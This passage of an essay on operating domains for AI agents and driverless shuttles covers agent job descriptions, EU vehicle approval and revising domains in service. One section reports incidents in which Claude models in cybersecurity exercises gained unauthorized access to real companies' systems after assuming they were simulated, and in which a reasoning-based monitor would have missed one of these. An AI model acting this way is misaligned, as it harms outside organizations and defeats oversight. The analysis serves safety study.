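| Accounts | It can use only the recruitment mailbox | Whether an applicant will take a friendly message as a job offer |
| Spending | It can spend $300 per applicant and $3,000 a month | Whether paying for one applicant's flight is unfair to another |
| People affected | It can contact only applicants and interviewers | Who else will see the message or suffer from it |

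Engineers can easily enforce the limits in the middle column with the rule checks they already use for agents. The questions in the right-hand column are about meaning, fairness and indirect effects. For example, the agent might confirm an interview by writing to an applicant's work address, where a colleague reads the message and tells her boss that she is looking for another job. The agent has kept to all five limits and still harmed the applicant. The employer can add a rule about work addresses, but nobody knows whether the list of exceptions is then complete.

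Behavior seems harder to keep within bounds than content. In a benchmark that Bensalem and colleagues cite, none of sixteen popular agents scored above 60% for safety. The agents scored 68.4% for content safety but only 30.4% for behavioral safety. Newer models would probably do better on both.

### Giving the agent a job description

Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, compares an agent without a clear domain to a clever new employee whom nobody has told what the job is. The remedy is an "Agentic Job Description" with five parts:

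- the mission, which is the result the agent should achieve
- the workplace, meaning the systems and people it deals with
- the scope, which sets its authority and prohibitions
- the operational context, such as manuals, records of past tasks and available tools
- the evaluation method, which determines how anyone will know that the task is done

One of Park's two examples is a business travel assistant. It may make provisional bookings and draft payments within company limits, but it must block violations of travel policy, such as an unauthorized business-class booking. It checks that a ticket has arrived by email before treating a booking as made, and the traveler approves the final itinerary.

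The other example is an agent that supervises factory equipment. It may stop a machine by itself when sensor readings suggest danger, and it then checks that the rotation speed has fallen to zero. It may not restart the machine or pay for parts without a manager's approval. This difference makes sense because an unnecessary stop wastes production time, while a mistaken restart could injure someone.

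A request such as "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week" is too vague for anyone to specify in advance. Park therefore has the agent turn each request into a detailed specification at runtime, using company rules and past trips. This suits open-ended work, but the agent then writes part of its own instructions. Approved results also go back into its memory. If a traveler once accepts an expensive hotel because a conference has filled the city, the agent might treat this as a lasting preference, and its domain would widen without anyone deciding that it should.

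Park also recommends defining the mission by its result, such as "prevent accident" instead of "stop equipment", so the agent has room to reason. That makes the prohibitions in the scope more important, since an agent with a broad goal has more ways to pursue it.

There is little evidence for the method. Both examples are worked out on paper, without measurements, and Park is looking for partners to test them. The paper also presents a formula as proof that repeated checking brings an agent to its goal, but the formula only states this convergence without deriving it.

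### Sorting the constraints

In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from the constraints of a profession. They classify each one by whether anyone has stated it, whether it is known before the task begins, and whether it is mandatory. A privacy law is explicit, known in advance and "hard". A preference a user mentions halfway through a conversation is explicit, new and "soft". Many professional standards are implicit, so the researchers visited schools and sat in on medical team meetings to learn them.

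Three Australian projects used the approach. One project's system marks practice exams on a platform with more than 5,700 registered students, another's prepares care plans for people with chronic diseases, and the third's predicts which local councils are at risk of financial distress.

In the medical project, every item in a care plan must be listed with the evidence that supports it. The system flagged one patient's record because it listed a pending result from a government bowel cancer test, although the patient was outside the age range for receiving the test automatically. A clinician confirmed the discrepancy.

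The council project shows how using a system can expose a flaw in its boundary. The first model's results revealed inconsistencies in the auditors' past assessments. The auditors realized that their criteria had combined short-term cash shortages with long-term financial problems, and they separated the two. Xu and colleagues report that a second model agreed more closely with the auditors, but they give no figure. One would also expect some improvement after the auditors had clarified the standard.

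All the results are qualitative, with no comparison against systems built in another way. People review the important outputs, so the projects provide little evidence about agents that act alone. The paper also warns that a model doesn't always comply with a constraint given as context, which fits the results of the airline booking tests.

### When the surroundings are not what the agent was told

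Any boundary for an agent assumes that the agent is operating where its designers think it is. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which this assumption was false. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. None of the instructions specified which systems were part of the exercise.

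In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to their surroundings as simulated. It changed its view after a closer investigation, and now thinks the models were biased toward concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, and found no attempt to hide it.

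One can interpret the incidents as domain exits that the systems failed to recognize, although Anthropic doesn't discuss operational domains. Isolation from the internet was a condition of the exercise. This interpretation is imperfect, because that condition was false from the start and nobody had written down a full domain. An out-of-distribution detector would probably not have helped, since real websites are familiar to a language model.

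In the three incidents that Anthropic analyzed in depth, the models went wrong in different ways. One model tested whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It stopped when it later realized its mistake, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Another correctly recognized that its target was a real company but misjudged its permission, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no authorization.

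Claude Mythos 5 is the most worrying case because recognizing that it might have left its domain did little to make it stop. Clearer evidence that the environment was real led it to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In one simulated version of such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was correct in this case.

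Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. Someone should therefore independently verify conditions like this before the agent starts. A monitor also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested, which relies on a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. The shuttle had a similar problem with its fence, and the same default would help here. An agent that cannot confirm that a system is simulated and in scope should treat it as real and off limits.

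### Judgment where the instructions run out

Some developers rely less on written boundaries and more on the model's judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave, dated October 29, 2026. Under the new version, models should understand human intentions and values well enough to act sensibly in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision also removes much of the detailed style guidance.

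OpenAI still sets firm limits. Developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models also must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models puts more weight on rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that, under the draft, a model should let a task fail if the only way to finish it is to get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet trained models on the draft.

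The difference would matter if an applicant wrote to the recruiting agent from a hospital the night before her interview. Suppose the agent's instructions require all interviews to take place by Friday and don't mention illness. An agent that relies on judgment might offer her the following Tuesday. The employer would probably want that, unless the deadline exists to give everyone the same time to prepare. An agent that follows Microsoft's principle would leave the interview unbooked and report the problem. The employer could see exactly why it stopped, but the applicant might lose her chance if nobody read the report in time.

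Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent handles 2,000 requests a month and its instructions do not settle 100 of them. If it decides those 100 itself and gets 95 right, it makes 5 mistakes. If it refers them all to a person who needs 6 minutes for each, the referrals take 10 hours of staff time. Preventing a few badly timed interviews might not justify the 10 hours, because they are easy to correct, but preventing five messages that reveal a job search to an applicant's boss would justify them.

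Judgment also has to be reliable in the cases where people need it most. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that several considerations already support the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples give a model little help with difficult cases. A model that relies on judgment can also reason its way to the conclusion that an action is permitted, as Claude appears to have done.

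A rule against workarounds has a different weakness, which is that it helps only where there is another rule to work around. Anthropic's exercises had no written scope, so a model could have obeyed every explicit limit on its targets and still attacked a real company. The recruiting agent's employer could use both approaches by enforcing the limits on tools, accounts and spending, and letting the agent use judgment within them when a person can easily undo the result. The agent should stop and ask if a mistake would be hard to undo, or if it has reason to doubt a fact its permission depends on.

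## Approving the domain and revising it in service

Before the shuttle carries passengers, someone who did not write its moral ODD should decide whether to accept that ODD. Europe has a procedure for approving the physical part of a domain. A reviewer can borrow much of that procedure, but it does not cover most moral conditions.

### How Europe approves a driverless vehicle

The EU approves driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers vehicles that work in a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and cars that park themselves. A shuttle between a station and a hospital would probably fall into the second group.

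The manufacturer sets the domain. The system must recognize conditions such as rain, fog, light, time of day and lane markings, anticipate leaving its domain, and come to a safe stop when it reaches the boundary. The manufacturer must also argue that the vehicle is no riskier than human-driven vehicles in a similar service, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. An approval authority spot-checks this argument to see whether it is "understandable and logical", then carries out or witnesses tests on a track and on the road. Simulation can supply only some of the evidence.

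The physical rules require a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle only has to slow by 20 km/h before impact. A running child moves at about 11 km/h, so the first requirement doesn't apply. If a child came out from behind a parked van, the shuttle could hit the child at 5 km/h while driving at 25 km/h and still comply, but at 15 km/h it would have to stop. The rules therefore support the council's lower limit at the school gate but don't require it.

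### Whether anyone reviews the moral conditions

For unavoidable risks to life, the regulation has the same two moral rules as Germany's: the vehicle must not weigh people by personal characteristics or give its occupants priority. Although these rules govern how a vehicle behaves in an emergency, they don't require anyone to ask whether it should be on a particular street or whose reasons its domain reflects. Assessors must know the standards for functional safety and be able to relate them to cybersecurity, but the regulation doesn't require them to know anything about ethics or public consultation.

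An authority could still look at some moral conditions, because it may request extra scenarios from within the domain. Member states also keep the right to regulate traffic and local transport services. Where national law allows it, a council could attach moral conditions to its permission for the service without changing the vehicle's approval.

That may be the better place for them, because some moral conditions fit the European format badly. A vehicle must stop at the edge of its ODD, so the company would have to record the 10 km/h limit near unaccompanied children as a restriction inside the domain. The standing permission to cross a solid line to make way for an ambulance would depend on national law, since the regulation requires vehicles to obey local traffic rules.

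### What a reviewer should ask for

| Ask for | Send it back if |
|---|---|
| The reason for each condition, and who gave it | The design team is the only source |
| The observable sign, with its known errors | The error rates are averages that could hide one group |
| Value-conflict scenarios, with results | The company set the pass criteria after seeing the results |
| The means of enforcing each condition | A condition depends on everyone remembering it |
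| The exit table | A row ends with a call to the operator and no fallback |
| A named owner for each condition | The owner has no power to change it |
| The cases deliberately excluded | Nobody asked the people who lose the service |

A company could supply all of this without showing that its domain is acceptable, so the reviewer should ask for an argument that connects the documents. Safety engineers sometimes draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the notation's use for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. It also describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Some of the arm's requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed the hardware's limitations. A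 reviewer should therefore ask for some results from the actual street.

### One claim argued through

Suppose the company claims that its 10 km/h rule adequately protects children who are alone near the school. The counts below are invented. The stopping distances are based on the braking that the European regulation assumes for vehicles with belted passengers, and exclude the time needed to detect the child.

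| Part of the claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| These children need special care | Parents, pupils and the head teacher describe children stepping out without warning | Nobody asked parents whose children arrive by wheelchair |
| The sign picks them out | It covered 360 of 400 children whom observers saw alone near the lane | Most of the other 40 were tall, or stood next to a stranger |
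| The limit is low enough | The shuttle stops in 1.3 meters from 10 km/h, against 5.7 meters from 25 km/h | A child can step out closer than that |
| The shuttle keeps to the limit | No failures in 300 staged passes | The tests included few parked cars |
| Someone answers for the rule | The council's road safety officer has signed it and can change it | The officer's deputy has not been trained |

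With no failures in 300 passes, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The sign covers 90% of the children, so the limit works for at least 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, of them. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from children the sign doesn't cover, so thousands more braking tests would hardly reduce it. Extending the rule to anyone standing alone near the lane during school hours would help more, and the reviewer could make approval depend on that change.

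The 99% also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If the testers staged every pass on a dry day beside an empty curb, the reviewer knows little about how the system will perform on a wet morning with cars parked along the road.

The council has to judge whether 89% is adequate, because no calculation can show that it is. The council should also say that it has made this judgment. A comparison would help, for example with how often drivers of the existing bus slow down for the same children.

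### The public as test subjects

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyzes the European regulation as a response to vehicles whose behavior nobody can fully verify in a laboratory. He finds three changes in how regulators work. They use operational design domains to limit the scope of automated driving. They test the behavior of the whole system in scenarios rather than the mechanisms of its parts. They also rely on road tests and on surveillance after the vehicles are on the market, which removes the boundary between testing and deployment.

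He concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainties and leaves both the technology and the rules to be adjusted later. This makes the public subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory".

A regulator could reply that there is no other way to get the evidence. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) gives the example of a Google car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, a scene no plausible simulation would have included. The time needed for testing also supports this reply. A footnote in the regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than four and a half years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles running 12 hours a day.

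The regulator could add that it has limited the exposure. Until this year, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift that limit, but only for automated parking, which takes place at very low speed, and with extra technical requirements. Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, is preparing for approvals without a limit on numbers from around 2027, but assumes they will still be restricted to specific uses and environments.

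This reply is fairly convincing about the amount of risk but much weaker on how the public are treated. Unlike a volunteer in a medical trial, a cyclist on the shuttle's route is not told the risks beforehand and cannot refuse them. The regulation requires manufacturers to report to authorities and the Commission, but not to tell the people on the street. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), proposes an EU agency that would investigate serious collisions independently and publish its findings.

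A moral ODD makes the problem more serious because the uncertainty is partly about what people find acceptable. The council can't ask every passer-by for consent, but it could publish the domain, the doubts that the reviewer accepted and a monthly list of incidents. It could also give residents a way to have a condition reviewed.

### When to revise the domain, and who may do it

The European regulation already sets some deadlines. A manufacturer must report a collision with injuries without delay, and driving outside the ODD within a month if it needs to fix the cause. It reports on safety every year, and its safety management certificate lasts at most three years. These deadlines would miss many moral problems. The list of reportable events has no heading for a frightened cyclist or a refused passenger. The town therefore needs its own triggers:

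| Event | Immediate step | Who decides on a lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is hurt, or the shuttle drives outside its domain | The operator takes it out of service | Council, after an independent review |
| The logs confirm a complaint | The road safety officer may lower a limit | The condition's owner |
| Operators keep overriding the same condition | None | The owner, with the people it protects |
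| The place changes, for example because the school opens a class for deaf pupils | The head teacher may extend the school-hours limit to the whole day | Council |
| The company installs new software or sensors | The company reruns the scenario catalog | The reviewer, if any result has changed |
| A year passes without any of these | None | Council, after consulting the affected groups again |

Narrowing a domain should be easier than widening it, because a mistaken restriction usually does less harm than a mistaken permission. California's order keeping Waymo's cars off freeways is a large-scale example of a quick restriction. But restrictions stop people from making journeys, and they may stay in place because nobody remembers to lift them. An emergency restriction could expire after two weeks unless the council confirms it. Only the council should be able to widen the domain, and only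 after the reviewer has seen new evidence.

The shuttle itself should have no such power. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) distinguishes explicit updating, in which designers or regulators decide on a change, from implicit updating, in which a system or its user learns from experience. It seems reasonable to let the shuttle learn to recognize children better but not to let it change the speed limit. Even so, if new software classifies more children as accompanied, the shuttle will slow down less often although nobody has edited the rule, which is why a software update is on the list of triggers.

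### From a complaint to a changed condition

Rakow and colleagues propose that each vehicle keep a conflict knowledge base, a database of the new or unresolved conflicts it encounters. Engineers match complaints with the vehicle's logs to work out which values conflicted. The database also provides information to "rule authorities", outside bodies that issue changes to the rules.

Suppose a cyclist complains that the shuttle frightened her on a wet evening. The log shows a gap of 1.6 meters, which is within the rules. The engineers can't investigate further if the shuttle recorded only distance and speed, but if it also recorded standing water, they may find that the shuttle soaked her. They can then add the case to the scenario catalog, and the council might require a gap of 2 meters on wet roads. The team then reruns the whole catalog, as it does after any other repair.

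The records required by law would not be enough for this. The regulation requires a vehicle to record events such as collisions, emergency maneuvers and requests to a remote operator, but not ordinary close passes. The team has to decide in advance what else to log, and extra logging can intrude on people's privacy.

Rakow and colleagues suggest that changing a domain's entry and exit conditions may be a way to adapt a vehicle in service, but they leave open how best to do this and who should act as a rule authority. For the shuttle, the council is the obvious candidate, subject to national law.

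### Correction or convenience

A company that earns more from a wider domain will find reasons to widen it. Suppose it asks to raise the speed limit at the gate during school hours from 15 to 20 km/h because the shuttle has gone a school year without a collision there. The change would save 12 seconds each time the shuttle passes.

The shuttle makes 8 passes in school hours on each of about 200 school days, or 1,600 in all. That record supports a collision rate below about 1 in 530 passes, which is too weak a bound to be very reassuring outside a school. The company also collected it at 15 km/h, so it provides little evidence about safety at 20 km/h, where the stopping distance is 3.9 meters instead of 2.5. The reason for the limit also still applies, since children continue to step out without warning.

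Lifting the unaccompanied-child limit along a stretch where the council has just built a fence would also save the company time, but the fence addresses the reason written beside the rule. A reviewer can therefore ask whether the new evidence bears on that reason, and whether the company would have accepted equally strong evidence for a stricter limit. The reviewer can also check the history of changes. If the domain has changed twenty times and grown every time, learning is probably not the only reason. The pattern is easier to see when each condition has its own entry, as in the Chinese standard.

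Commercial reasons for a change can be legitimate. A faster shuttle might allow a lower fare or an extra evening service, and the council may decide that these are worth some loss of protection. The company should make that case openly instead of presenting the change as a safety finding.

### What evidence there is for the method

None of the work discussed so far reports a deployed moral ODD or an experiment comparing one with an ordinary ODD. The Delft group presents the idea as a reasoned proposal, and Rakow and colleagues support theirs with worked examples. Calvert collected no data and describes ways of measuring meaningful human control as a subject of continuing research. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems in general unresolved and include moral traffic agents in a research agenda. A company may have built something similar under another name, but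 the case for the method as a whole currently rests on argument and examples, though researchers have tested some of its parts separately.

Researchers could test the procedure described here by giving many design teams the same simulated shuttle and town and assigning the teams at random to three groups. One group would write an ordinary ODD. Another would use the procedure to write a moral ODD. The third would get the same extra time and budget as the moral ODD teams but no procedure, because any team might do better if it spent longer thinking about the people on the street.

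Residents, cyclists, wheelchair users and ambulance crews would meanwhile compile scenarios that the teams do not see. A panel drawn from the same groups would watch each shuttle and judge whether it behaved acceptably, without knowing which team had designed it. The researchers would also count refused trips, since a shuttle could avoid most objections by refusing to run. Halfway through, they could change the town, for instance by opening the class for deaf pupils, and measure how long each team took to notice and respond.

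The number of teams matters more than the number of scenarios. Suppose the panel accepts 70% of the behavior from ordinary domains, the researchers want to detect a rise to 80%, and teams within a group typically differ by 10 points. The researchers would need about 16 teams in each group, or 48 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Student teams could make this affordable, though they might work differently from a carmaker's engineers. If the teams with extra time but no procedure did as well as those using the procedure, the procedure would have added little beyond the time it takes.

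A later trial could run a real shuttle under two domains in alternate weeks and compare complaints, close passes and refusals. Both domains would have to include every protection already known to work. The trial would also be the kind of experiment on the public that Eriksson criticizes, so the researchers should ask the people on the route before starting.
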